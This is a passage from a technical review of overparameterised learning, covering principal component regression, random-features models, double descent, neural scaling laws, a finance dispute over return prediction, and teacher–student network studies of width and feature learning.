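$$\frac{1-\dfrac{p/n}{(\mu-1)^2}}{1+\dfrac{p/n}{\mu-1}}$$

when μ is larger than 1 + √(p/n), and zero otherwise. In the latent space model μ is 1 + p/s, so the expression becomes

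$$\frac{1-s^2/(np)}{1+s/n}.$$

With 20 factors and 400 examples, this is 0.94 at 100 features and 0.95 at 400 or more. The interpolation threshold has no visible effect on it. More features make the inputs higher-dimensional, but they also make the factors stand out more, and the two effects nearly cancel.

A factor that only a few features measure can still be missing from the leading components. With 100 examples and 400 features, its direction needs a variance above 3, compared with 1 for a noise direction, for the leading components to capture even part of it in the limit.

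The number of components also affects the error. Keeping 8 of 10 equally important factors leaves about a fifth of the signal unrecovered, however many features there are. Keeping too many raises the variance, as Gedon and colleagues note in their advice on choosing k. *No double descent in PCA* (Gedon, 2023) presents an earlier stage of the work, which also used genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, with about 1.1 million nucleotides each. It concludes that using enough components is crucial for low error. *Prediction under latent factor regression* (Bing, Bunea and colleagues, 2020) proves error bounds for finite samples when the analyst chooses the number of components from the data.

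Principal component regression needs the informative directions to have high variance. When all features have equal variance, Gedon's formula shows that k components, with k below n, recover only a fraction k/p of the signal. This is the n/p rule of minimum-norm regression with k in place of n. Huang, Hogg and Villar likewise show that compressing the features avoids the infinite error at p = n for some data models but not all.

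With very many features, compression makes little difference. In the latent space model with infinite p, regression on s estimated components and minimum-norm regression on all the features give the same predictions, because both amount to ridge regression on the factors with a penalty of s. Choosing the right number of components therefore matters most near the threshold.

### Why another study of principal components finds double descent

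Xu and Hsu also study principal component regression, but their curve has a peak, and the best model lies beyond it when there is no label noise. This result does not contradict Gedon and colleagues, because the two studies vary different things.

Gedon and colleagues fix the number of components and add measured features. The regression step keeps the same 8, 10 or 50 coefficients along each curve, so it never gets close to having barely enough to fit the training labels exactly. Xu and Hsu fix the data and vary the number of components they keep. When that number reaches n, the regression step becomes unstable, as it does with any other n features.

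The studies also make different assumptions about where the signal lies. Gedon and colleagues assume a few informative directions and many noisy ones. In Xu and Hsu's data, every component affects the answer, so dropping any of them omits signal. Consider 300 examples with noiseless labels and 1,000 components, where the j-th component has variance 1/j. By Xu and Hsu's formulas, the lowest error below the interpolation threshold is 3.4, at 87 components. Using all 1,000 lowers the error to 2.1, because the minimum-norm solution can partly use the signal that compression discards.

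The effect of label noise on this comparison depends on how fast the variances fall. If the j-th component has variance j^(−κ) with κ below 1, the signal that a small model omits grows with the total number of components and eventually outweighs any fixed amount of noise, so models beyond the threshold do better. When κ is above 1, as in the earlier 1/j² example, the omitted signal shrinks to zero, and any fixed amount of noise removes the advantage.

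Xu and Hsu also assume that the analyst knows the true components. They call this an "oracle" method and suggest that an analyst with plenty of unlabelled data could approximate it. In their main comparison, the assumption helps only the smaller models. The model that keeps every component is minimum-norm regression on all the features, which requires no knowledge of the components, and it still beats the smaller models in the noiseless case.

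### Many factors and a power law

The advantage of very wide models in the latent space model depends on having far fewer factors than training examples. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, study the opposite case, in which the hidden factors outnumber both the examples and the features. They wanted to explain why the error of large language models falls as a power law in model size and in the amount of data.

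Each answer is a weighted sum of all s factors, with random weights. The variance of the factor ranked I falls as I^(−(1+α)), where α is positive, so early factors matter most but none is negligible. Each of the p features is a random mixture of all the factors, with no measurement error. The fit uses a ridge penalty tuned for each combination of model size and sample size.

In simulations with up to 6,000 factors and noiseless labels, the test error closely followed

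$$L_0\left(\frac1p+\frac1n\right)^{\alpha},$$

where L₀ is a constant. A rough count of the factors explains this form. A model with p features and n examples can resolve about as many factors as the smaller of the two numbers allows. The factors it can't resolve act as error, and the total variance of those beyond rank k falls roughly as k^(−α).

The formula implies diminishing returns to width. With 1,000 examples and α = 1, the error is 0.011L₀ at 100 features, 0.002L₀ at 1,000 and 0.0011L₀ at 10,000, and it approaches 0.001L₀ as the number of features grows. Widening the model never increases the error, but past p = n it can at most halve it, because the data can't determine any more factors.

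The power law holds only while s is much larger than both n and p. If either exceeds s, Maloney and colleagues find a different regime, which experiments on language models had not yet shown. Once p reaches s, every further feature is an exact weighted sum of earlier ones. If n has also reached s and the labels are noiseless, ordinary regression recovers the answer perfectly, so the error cannot keep following the power law. Features beyond the s-th remain useful in Hastie and colleagues' model because, unlike these exact sums, each has its own measurement error, and averaging over more features reduces the effect of those errors.

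The formula has no double descent peak at p = n, because the tuned penalty suppresses the small singular values that would cause one. Maloney and colleagues conclude that a regularised model should grow in step with the data, with p equal to n. The model can learn about one more factor from each new example, and it needs one more parameter to represent that factor. For a fixed sum or product of p and n, the formula's value is lowest when the two are equal. Without a penalty, setting p equal to n would put every model at the peak. Maloney and colleagues caution that their result is for linear models on fixed features and may not carry over to networks that learn their own features.

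If real data had only a few hidden factors, the variances of the inputs along successive principal directions should drop sharply after the last factor. Maloney and colleagues looked for this drop in a standard set of small colour images and in numerical representations of Wikipedia text. In both, the variances followed an approximate power law from about the tenth direction onwards, with no natural cut-off between informative and uninformative directions. With such data, there is no obvious number of components to keep, and no reason to expect the error to level off after a few dozen factors.

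## Networks with fixed random hidden units

A network can gain features without anyone adding columns to the data, because each new hidden unit computes one from the existing inputs. The simplest network of this kind is the random-features model. It has one hidden layer, whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output weights. Rahimi and Recht introduced the method in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. The network's prediction is

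$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{w_j\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here x is a list of d inputs, w_j holds the fixed weights of hidden unit j, and a_j is its output weight. The activation function φ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Since only the output weights are trained, fitting the model is linear regression on m random features. The minimum-norm solution and the ridge penalty work as before.

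The model also approximates some networks in which every weight is trained. In "lazy" training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear regression on features fixed by its starting weights.

### Width, input dimension and sample size

A linear regression on raw inputs has one coefficient per input variable. Random features let an experimenter vary the width m while keeping the input dimension d fixed. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the test error in the limit where m, d and the number of training examples n all grow in fixed proportion. They assumed that both the inputs and the random weights vary equally in every direction.

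The activation function is the sum of a constant, a straight line and a curved remainder. For a ReLU unit, the straight line accounts for 73% of the variance and the remainder for 27%, a ratio of about 2.75. In Mei and Montanari's limit, the remainder has the same effect on test error as independent noise, so each hidden unit acts as a noisy measurement of a random mixture of the inputs. This is close to the latent space model of Hastie and colleagues, with the d inputs as the hidden factors.

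The sample size n sets the interpolation threshold, which is at m = n. The width m determines how precisely the hidden layer as a whole measures the inputs. The input dimension d determines how many quantities the network must estimate from the training data. If the target is a weighted sum of the inputs, it depends on a single direction, so the informative dimension s is 1. The network still has to find that direction in the d-dimensional input space, because its random weights don't favour any direction.

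### Where the lowest error lies

The following test errors come from Mei and Montanari's formula for ReLU units with a vanishing ridge penalty, with the label noise added back. There are 100 inputs and 300 training examples, and the target is a weighted sum of the inputs with a total signal of 1.

| Hidden units (m) | No label noise | Noise variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 1.05 |
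| 100 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 150 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| 300 | infinite | infinite |
| 400 | 0.46 | 1.33 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 3,000 | 0.044 | 0.33 |
| Limit of very large m | 0.028 | 0.29 |

The error is lowest in the limit of very large width, with or without noise. Mei and Montanari prove that the error always falls with width past the threshold. In linear regression on equally scaled features, by contrast, the signal lost to shrinkage grows past the threshold. New random units don't weaken the signal in that way, because they are computed from the same 100 inputs.

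Without a penalty, a wide network can have higher error than a very small one. In this example, if the signal-to-noise ratio is below about 0.33, a model with no hidden units has lower error than every network past the threshold. When Mei and Montanari used the best penalty at each width, they found the lowest error at very large width for every signal-to-noise ratio they examined.

The best penalty for a very wide network depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. Below a critical ratio some penalty helps, and above it the best penalty is vanishingly small. The expression for the critical ratio simplifies to the variance of the linear part divided by the variance of the remainder, which is 2.75 for the ReLU. Like the measurement errors in the latent space model, the remainders act as a built-in ridge penalty, here with strength Λ = d/2.75, or about 36 for d = 100 inputs. By the rule for equally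 variable features, the ideal strength is d divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 5 the ideal is 20, so the network already shrinks its coefficients too much. At a ratio of 0.1 the ideal is 1,000, and an explicit penalty has to supply most of it.

The wide network in this example therefore does little more than ridge regression on the raw inputs. With noise, ordinary regression on the 100 inputs would have a test error of about 0.30, almost the same as the network's 0.29. Without noise, its error would be zero, while the network's stays at 0.028. Most of the improvement with width comes from reducing the error that a small random hidden layer introduces.

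When m and n grow only in proportion to d, the hidden layer can't learn curved relationships, so the full variance of the target's curved part remains in the test error. Mei and Montanari compared three targets with the same linear part, the first input x₁. One added label noise with variance 0.5. The others had noiseless labels and added either (x₁² − 1)/2 or x₁x₂/√2, which also have variance 0.5. With 100 inputs and 300 examples, the three test-error curves nearly coincided. The curved terms acted like label noise, even though they depended on only one or two inputs.

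### Variance from the random weights

Two networks trained on the same data will make different predictions if their random weights differ. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) measured how much this variation contributes to test error. They split the error of the random-features model into bias and three kinds of variance, which come from the label noise, the random weights and the choice of training inputs. They used a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, and its predictions closely matched simulations with 200 inputs.

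As the ridge penalty goes to zero, the variance from label noise and the variance from random weights become infinite at the threshold m = n, then fall as the network widens further. The bias and the variance from the choice of inputs stay finite at the threshold and are constant beyond it. The variance from random weights disappears as the width tends to infinity, but some of the variance from label noise remains because even an infinitely wide network fits noisy labels.

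This split helps explain the disagreement over whether bias diverges at the peak, since Mei and Montanari counted the variance from random weights as bias. Other splits are possible, and *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) points out that they depend on the order in which the analyst averages over the sources of randomness. For example, an effect that arises jointly from the weights and the data can count towards either.

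Averaging the predictions of several networks also reduces this variance. If K networks have independent random weights and the same training data, averaging divides both the variance from random weights and the peak from label noise by K. Past the threshold, averaging infinitely many networks gives the same result as making one network infinitely wide.

In the example with 300 training examples, Mei and Montanari's formula puts a single network's error above that of an infinitely wide one by

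$$\frac{n}{m-n}\,(0.145+\sigma^2).$$

Averaging K networks divides this excess by K. Ten networks with 600 hidden units each therefore do as well as one with 3,300 units. A single network with all 6,000 units does slightly better, but fitting it takes more computation, because ridge regression inverts a matrix with one row and column per hidden unit.

Below the threshold, averaging networks can work better than merging them. With 300 examples, merging two 150-unit networks produces a 300-unit network exactly at the error peak, whereas averaging their predictions avoids the peak. But averaging many networks with fewer hidden units than examples (m < n) doesn't reach the infinite-width result, because the average behaves like kernel regression with an extra ridge penalty, which raises the error.

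D'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues also tested averaging on five-layer networks that sorted small colour images into two groups, using only the first ten principal components of each image. When they rescaled the output to keep the weights close to their starting values, the average of 20 networks had a roughly constant test error past the threshold of about 30 units per layer. When the weights could move further, the average's test error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. They suggest that this may reflect a benefit of learning features, which the random-features model leaves out.

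### Two peaks as the data grows

Test error can peak twice as the number of training examples n grows and the width stays fixed. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting*, found one peak where n equals the input dimension d and another where n equals the number of hidden units m. When they varied the width with n fixed, they found only one peak, at m = n.

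The usual peak occurs at n = m, where the matrix of hidden-unit values has very small singular values, so the fit amplifies both the label noise and the inaccuracy of the random hidden layer. The second effect causes a peak even when the labels are noiseless.

The peak at n = d comes only from label noise. A wide network with nearly linear units resembles an ordinary regression on its d raw inputs, which peaks at n = d. The nonlinear parts of the units act as a ridge penalty, which keeps the peak finite, so it becomes prominent only when the labels are very noisy. With tanh units, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli saw both peaks at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, but only the one at n = m at a ratio of 2.

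The shape of the activation function determines which peak is larger. The S-shaped tanh function is much closer to a straight line than the ReLU, so its built-in penalty is weaker. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, Mei and Montanari's formula for very wide networks implies that label noise adds more than six times the signal variance to the test error at n = d with tanh units, and about twice the signal variance with ReLU units. Units that take the absolute value of their input have no linear part and produce only the peak at n = m.

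An explicit ridge penalty or averaging over ten networks shrank the peak at n = m but barely changed the one at n = d. The built-in penalty already regularises the peak at n = d, and averaging over random weights can't remove an error that comes from the labels. The same pattern appeared in tanh networks with 196 inputs when every weight was trained to imitate a teacher network, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2. The peak near n = d formed early in training. The other formed much later because gradient descent is slow to fit directions with small singular values.

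The position of the extra peak depends on all d inputs, including those that don't affect the answer. In the random-features version of this experiment, the answer again depended on a single direction, so the informative dimension was one and neither peak was near it. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, which complicates the pattern of peaks. With a standard set of small colour images, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli found several smaller peaks at sample sizes below d.

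### More random features with a tuned penalty

Nakkiran and colleagues showed that adding random directions never raises expected test error in tuned ridge regression when inputs vary equally in every direction, and they conjectured that this holds for other inputs. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, extended the result to random features for almost any target and input distribution. With the best non-negative penalty for each model, adding either random features or training examples never raises expected test error, and strictly lowers it if the features can express any part of the target.

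The result depends on several assumptions:

- The analyst draws every feature independently from the same distribution, so each new one is as useful on average as those already in the model.
- The model minimises squared error plus a ridge penalty, and the analyst retunes the penalty at every size.
- The label noise has the same variance for every input.
- The functions that make up the random features behave statistically like independent normal variables.

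The last assumption is an approximation. Simon and colleagues derived their error formula non-rigorously, then proved that its value can't rise. They tested the formula on random ReLU features fitted to 256 colour images, and its predictions closely matched the measured errors. Nakkiran and colleagues found that more data raised the error in a two-feature problem, but that problem falls outside these assumptions because only one of its features had very noisy labels.

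Simon and colleagues explain the benefit of width by treating a finite set of random features as a rough approximation to infinitely many, which improves with each added feature. This reasoning doesn't apply to adding irrelevant columns to the inputs, because that changes the distribution the features are drawn from.

For infinitely wide models, they also worked out when the best penalty is zero. They assumed that the variance of the features along the i-th principal direction falls as i^(−α), with α > 1, and that the signal in that direction falls as i^(−γ). An exact fit is then best for large samples if and only if

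$$\frac{\sigma^2}{E_0}\le\frac{\gamma-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)},$$

where E₀ is the test error of an exact fit to noiseless labels. With α = 1.5 and γ = 2, an exact fit is best as long as the noise variance is no more than two-thirds of E₀. The condition requires the signal to fall off at least as fast as the variance, which means that the coefficients aren't concentrated in low-variance directions. On three standard image datasets, the best models fitted the training labels almost exactly. When the researchers added label noise, some training error became optimal.

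### The cost of irrelevant inputs

The guarantee that more features don't hurt does not establish how low the error can go. Simon and colleagues define a "learnability" between 0 and 1 for each component of the target, which measures how much of that component the model captures. They show that the learnabilities of all components add up to at most the smaller of m and n. The model's random weights determine how this total is divided among the components before training uses any labels.

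If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the network's total learnability is divided among many functions. With 100 inputs on a sphere, there are 5,049 independent quadratic functions, and symmetry gives them all the same learnability. With 1,000 training examples, the total is at most 1,000, so none of these functions can have a learnability above 0.2, however wide the network is. If the target is the product of two inputs, the network captures at most a fifth of it, because the 5,048 irrelevant quadratic functions are just as learnable.

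*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) proves a general version of this limit. If the sample size lies between d^q and d^(q+1), where d is the number of input features, with a small margin at each end, kernel methods of this type can fit at most a polynomial of degree q. A random-features model has the same limit if its number of hidden units lies in that range, even with unlimited data. To learn a polynomial of degree q, the network therefore needs on the order of d^q examples and at least as many hidden units, even if the polynomial involves only two or three of the features.

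Under this rule, adding 90 irrelevant inputs to 10 useful ones multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly 100 for a quadratic target and roughly 1,000 for a cubic one. Extra hidden units can't offset this increase, because their random weights are as likely to point towards irrelevant inputs as useful ones. Networks that learn their features can avoid much of the increase by turning their weights towards the informative directions.

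The proof assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions. If the informative inputs vary more than the others, random features capture more of the signal, and so does minimum-norm regression.

### Thousands of features for twelve months of returns

A dispute in finance concerns an extreme use of random features. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou argued that forecasts of stock returns generally improve as the number of parameters grows beyond the number of observations, even with very little regularisation. They tested this on the US stock market, using the forecasts to decide how much to invest. They reported large and statistically significant gains over simpler models on data not used for fitting, and attributed much of the improvement to the models' ability to predict recessions.

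The method turns a small number of market predictors into thousands of random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of randomly weighted sums of the predictors. Its rolling training windows can be as short as 12 months, which gives more than a hundred features per training example.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy performed well in the historical data but disputes the reason. With far more features than months, the fit is close to kernel regression on the original predictors. Each forecast is then a weighted average of the 12 returns in the window, with more weight on months when the predictors had values similar to today's. Market predictors usually change slowly, so the most recent months tend to be the most similar. The strategy therefore buys after recent gains, as momentum investors do.

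The weights also shrink when the predictors become volatile, because past months are then less similar to the present. Nagel concludes that the method amounts to a momentum strategy that adjusts its position to volatility, and that such a strategy happened to do well in the historical period. This could also explain why the method appeared to predict recessions, since markets are often volatile when a recession begins.

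Nagel tested this explanation on artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. A method that had learned from the training returns should have bet on reversals, but the random-features method built the same momentum strategy as before and performed poorly. This happened because, for a fixed penalty, the form of the fit makes the weights on past returns depend only on the predictors, so reversals in the training returns can't make the weights on recent months negative.

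Fallahgoul (2025) raises a separate objection to the theory in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*. Researchers usually rescale each random feature using its values in the training window. Fallahgoul proves that this rescaling changes the similarity measure the features approximate and makes it depend on the training data, so standard results about random Fourier features no longer apply directly.

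In a 2025 reply to their critics, Kelly and Malamud distinguished a model's nominal complexity from the complexity it effectively uses. The distinction is sound, and the learnability budget makes it precise. With 12 training examples, the budget is at most 12, whether the model has a hundred features or ten thousand. But this also weakens the case that complexity produced the gains. Extra features bring the model closer to one particular kernel regression, and the historical gains alone are not enough to tell whether that regression found a signal in the predictors or simply suited the period. Nagel tested this more directly with artificial data, and the result favours his explanation.

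### Learning a rule and memorising exceptions

In all these studies, fitting a noisy label is at best harmless. Some tasks, though, have exceptions worth memorizing. A language model should learn that English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but it also has to memorize "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová study how spare capacity helps with both learning rules and memorizing exceptions.

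In this model, each training input has a label of +1 or −1. A fixed linear rule determines the label for most examples. The remaining fraction ε have random labels and are called "facts". The learner isn't told which examples are facts, so during training they are indistinguishable from label noise. After training, however, the researchers measure both how often the learner mislabels new inputs that follow the rule and how often it gets the facts wrong.

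A linear classifier on the raw inputs can't both recall facts and learn the rule well with any ridge penalty. A weak penalty helps it recall facts but distorts the rule it learns, and a stronger penalty does the opposite. Random-features models with more hidden units did better at both, and their results quickly approached those of an infinitely wide network as the width grew. Perfect recall requires enough hidden units. An infinitely wide network with any curved activation function can achieve it as the penalty approaches zero.

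The model learns the rule through the linear part of each hidden unit and memorizes the facts through the nonlinear remainder. In high dimensions, the remainders form a nearly unique pattern for each training example, so the model can correct its prediction for that example with little effect on others. The artificial columns that Muthukumar and colleagues used to explain ridge regression work in much the same way.

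With squared loss, one balance between the two parts is ideal. The variance of the linear part divided by that of the remainder should be

$$\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)^{-1},$$

which is about 1.06 when 10% of the labels are facts. A network with this balance and a vanishing penalty recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as any network in this class can with squared loss. The expression is the signal-to-noise ratio of the labels, so the condition matches Mei and Montanari's critical value. ReLU units have a ratio of 2.75, which makes them too linear for this task. They need a positive penalty to apply the rule as well as possible, and they then forget some of the facts.

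Even with spare capacity, the network learns the rule less efficiently than the best possible learner. With squared loss, its error on the rule falls in proportion to the square root of d/n, whatever the kernel or penalty, while the best possible learner's error falls in proportion to d/n. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the network's error but cuts the best possible learner's error to a quarter.

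Farné and colleagues also built a version of the task from 6,144 colour images, in which cats and dogs followed the rule and 1,228 cars had random labels. In a two-layer convolutional network with frozen random features, the output weights that best separated cats from dogs in new images failed to reproduce the labels of a substantial fraction of the cars. They then trained a four-layer network in full, froze its hidden layers and refitted only the output weights. The weights with the lowest test error reproduced every car's label, and the network was also much better at telling cats from dogs. The experiment doesn't show how training produced such features, or whether the extra layers were responsible.

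## Trained networks wider than the target needs

When training adjusts the hidden weights as well as the output weights, hidden units can align with the informative directions, unlike the fixed units of a random-features model. Spare units may then learn part of the target that the others missed, or they may fit noise. In teacher–student experiments, the teacher has s hidden units, each responding to one direction in the input space, and the student has m hidden units. These experiments help to separate the two effects because the researcher knows the informative dimension s.

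### Surplus units and label noise

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, trained students with L = m − s more hidden units than their teachers. They used online stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small step after each example and never reuses one. The student therefore has no fixed dataset to memorise and there is no interpolation threshold, so any harm from surplus units must have another cause.

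In the first set of experiments, they fixed all the output weights at 1 and trained only the hidden weights. With noiseless labels, the error of any student with at least s units eventually fell to zero. With noisy labels, it levelled off above zero. For S-shaped hidden units and a small learning rate η, the remaining error, on top of the label noise σ², is about

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\pi}\left(L+\frac{s}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

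The published formula has 2π in place of π because Goldt and colleagues halve the squared error.

The formula reflects a balance between label noise, which pushes the weights slightly off course, and later examples, which pull them back. Because the learning rate is constant, the noise keeps disturbing the weights, and every hidden unit keeps a small random error in them. In a useful unit, this error disturbs an otherwise correct response. A surplus unit has nothing in the target to copy, so its ideal weights are zero and it contributes only random error. It adds about 1.7 times (√3) as much error as a useful unit because an S-shaped function is steepest at zero, where errors in the weights change the output more.

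With four teacher units and a learning rate of 0.05, a student of the same width has an extra error of about 0.04σ². Doubling the student's width raises this to 0.10σ².

In an earlier version of the work, *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019), a student with three units learned from a teacher with two, and the surplus unit's weights shrank to about zero. In a student with five units, some units formed pairs with opposite weights, so their outputs cancelled. The output weights are fixed, so the student can't switch off a surplus unit there, and noise keeps disturbing the hidden weights.

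Error also grew with width for other activation functions. For linear units, the extra error is ησ²m/(2 − ηm), so the best student has one hidden unit, whatever the size of the teacher. This is because a sum of linear units is linear, and more units only add weights that pick up noise. ReLU students used several units to approximate each teacher unit, but their error also grew in proportion to L.

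The error still grew with width when Goldt and colleagues used images of handwritten digits as inputs, and when they averaged each step over a small batch of examples. They found no case in which weight decay improved a student with surplus units. A lower learning rate reduces the error, but training then takes more steps and, in online learning, more data. Even with a learning rate of 1/m, the error rose with width before levelling off. The exception was repeated training on a small training set, where students wider than the teacher had the lowest error.

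### Training the output weights as well

Surplus units can become useful when training also adjusts the output weights. Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of a student with five S-shaped units to imitate a teacher with two. Two of the student's units copied the first teacher unit, and the other three copied the second. Each group's output weights added up to roughly the output weight of the teacher unit it copied, so the student averaged several noisy estimates of each feature. The benefit resembles that of redundant features in the latent space model, except that here training creates the redundant features.

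For a teacher with one hidden unit and an output weight of 1, the extra error of this averaging solution at small learning rates is about

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\sqrt3\,\pi\,m}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.05, the two formulas give these extra errors, as multiples of σ²:

| Student's hidden units (m) | Hidden weights trained | Both layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0046 |
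| 5 | 0.073 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.0009 |

The last column assumes that training reaches the averaging solution. Training of wide students sometimes stalled for a long time with their units divided unevenly among the teacher's units, which left a slightly higher error.

When both layers of linear and ReLU networks were trained, the error stayed level as the student widened. Goldt and colleagues suggest that linear and ReLU units don't specialise in single teacher units, so they can't form groups that the student could average over to reduce the error.

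In a further experiment, the researchers fixed every output weight at 1/m and trained only the hidden weights. The error now fell with width, because smaller output weights act like a lower learning rate. These students even beat students with both layers trained from small starting weights. The better solution would have been stable under training of both layers, but gradient descent didn't reach it. In the linear case, all these students can represent the same functions, so the differences come from training rather than from what extra units let the network express.

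### Weights outside the informative directions

Each hidden unit also has spare capacity. With d inputs, it has d incoming weights, but if the target depends on only s directions, only s dimensions of that weight vector matter. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) analyse what online training does to the other d − s dimensions. Their networks have about as many hidden units as inputs, the target depends on a few directions, and the labels contain no noise.

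At the start of training, the irrelevant parts of the weights are random and independent across units. An irrelevant change in the input therefore raises the output of some units and lowers the output of others, and most of the effect cancels when the network sums them. Training weakens this cancellation. After each example, the irrelevant parts of every unit's weights move along the same line, by an amount that depends on the network's error and the unit's own state. Demir and Doğan prove that part of this movement follows the teacher's signal and is coordinated across units, so it builds up over many steps. Units then respond to irrelevant inputs together, which adds variance to the predictions.

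In a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 ReLU units, the strongest of these shared patterns accounted, per unit, for only about 5.5% of the variance of the irrelevant weights, but it was about 40% as large as the variance of the informative weights. Halving both the inputs and the units barely changed its size per unit, so it probably isn't an artefact of small networks.

In another simulation, with 300 inputs, 300 ReLU units and one informative direction, Demir and Doğan compared several ways of training the hidden layer. Freezing all the hidden weights, as in a random-features model, gave the highest test error, and ordinary training did much better. The best method trained the informative part of each weight vector but kept the irrelevant part pointing in its starting direction. It learned the informative direction about as fast as ordinary training did, so faster learning of that direction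 doesn't explain its lower error. A simpler version of this method, which trained 301 parameters instead of 90,300, had almost the same test error.

The simulation supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't isolate it. Freezing the irrelevant directions also stopped the irrelevant weights from growing in overall size, which could have lowered the error by itself. The proofs require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. An analyst couldn't apply the best method directly, since it requires knowing the informative direction in advance. The comparison kept the width at 300, so it is evidence about which weights to train, not how many units to use. Demir and Doğan add that previously irrelevant directions may carry signal if the task changes.

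### Width as a search for informative inputs

Extra hidden units help most when the informative inputs are hard to find. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) study an extreme case called sparse parity. They compare it to a light bulb with d switches, of which only s matter. Flipping any one of those s switches always toggles the light, however the others are set. The learner sees random settings of all d switches and whether the light is on for each, and has to work out which switches matter.

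The task is hard because a group of switches that leaves out any relevant one is statistically unrelated to the light, so there are no partial clues. With 50 switches and four relevant ones, there are 230,300 possible sets of four. About 25 random examples would almost always be enough to rule out every wrong set, but checking all the sets takes a great deal of computation. Computer scientists conjecture that no method that tolerates noise can do much better than trying them one by one.

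Edelman and colleagues adapt a standard lower bound to gradient descent. For at least one choice of relevant switches, training can succeed with a probability greater than δ only if, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\text{parameters}\times\text{steps}\times\text{examples} > \frac{\delta}{2}\binom{d}{s}.$$

The last symbol is the number of possible sets. The bound allows for small worst-case errors in each gradient step. Its left-hand side is a product, so a larger network may be able to make up for a smaller dataset.

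They then prove that networks can make this exchange. Each hidden unit starts with a weight of 1 on q randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the others. The chance that these q inputs include all s relevant ones is roughly (q/d)^s. A unit that has all the relevant inputs needs about q^(s−1) examples to identify them, compared with d^(s−1) for a unit connected to every input, because it has fewer irrelevant inputs to rule out. A smaller q reduces the number of examples these units need but makes them rarer, so the network must be wider to contain some. With four relevant inputs, cutting q to a fifth multiplies the required width by 625 and divides the required number of examples by 125. This theorem applies when q is large compared with s. For q below s, they have only a partial result, that one training step can produce a small group of units that approximately computes the answer.

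The extra units therefore give the network more initial guesses at the informative features, which helps only if training can improve a good guess. If the hidden weights stay close to their starting values, the network needs on the order of d^s examples at any width, much like the random-features networks in the previous section.

About 200,000 training runs supported this explanation, using networks with 10 to 100,000 hidden units and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and training steps. With enough width, they learned the rule perfectly from far fewer than d^s examples. The same pattern appeared with ordinary dense starting weights, although sparse ones did better, and two connections per unit worked best. In narrower networks, adding data sometimes made success less likely, which is a form of double descent in the number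 of examples. This effect disappeared in wider networks.

Parity is an artificial problem, so Edelman and colleagues also tested 16 classification tasks with tabular data. Neural networks often do worse than random forests on such data, partly because many of the columns are uninformative and partly because the answer can change abruptly with a few of the others. The researchers varied the size of the training sample for each dataset, and test accuracy improved almost steadily with width, even on small samples. Sparse starting weights sometimes helped too, especially on the smallest samples, and some of the networks beat tuned random forests. The researchers call these tests preliminary. The gains from width here are also weaker evidence for the search mechanism than the parity results, because wider networks can improve for other reasons, such as averaging.

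### How many features the data can support

In sparse parity, even a small dataset is enough to identify the informative inputs. But if a dataset contains too little information about some of the teacher's features, no amount of searching will find them. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) calculate how many of the teacher's features can be learned from a given dataset, and call this number the teacher's effective width.

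Their teacher has s hidden units, and s is comparable to the number of inputs d. Unit i has output weight vᵢ, the squared output weights sum to 1, and the units are in decreasing order of importance. The calculation concerns an ideal learner that knows how the teacher was built but not its hidden weights, and so achieves the lowest possible average error ε. From the point of view of one feature, whatever the learner hasn't yet worked out about the others behaves like additional label noise with variance ε. Feature i is learnable only if

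$$\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}>\lambda_*,$$

where λ* is a constant that depends on the activation function. The left-hand side is the feature's signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by the number of examples per input.

A feature doesn't become learnable gradually. Let q measure how well the data determine its direction, from 0 for not at all to 1 for exactly. Writing λ for the left-hand side of the condition, the ideal learner's q is the value that maximises

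$$\lambda\,g(q)+q+\ln(1-q),$$

where g(q) is the correlation between a hidden unit's output and that of a unit whose direction overlaps with it by q. Nguyen and Barbier consider activation functions with no quadratic part, such as tanh, and show that the linear part doesn't affect the result. For small q, g(q) is then proportional to q³ at most, while the other two terms add up to about −q²/2. A slight alignment with the feature therefore always costs more than it gains. As n grows, a second maximum at a much larger q eventually overtakes the one at zero, and q jumps. The teacher's features become learnable one after another, strongest first.

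If the output weights fall as vᵢ ∝ i^(−β), with β > 1/2, the effective width grows as

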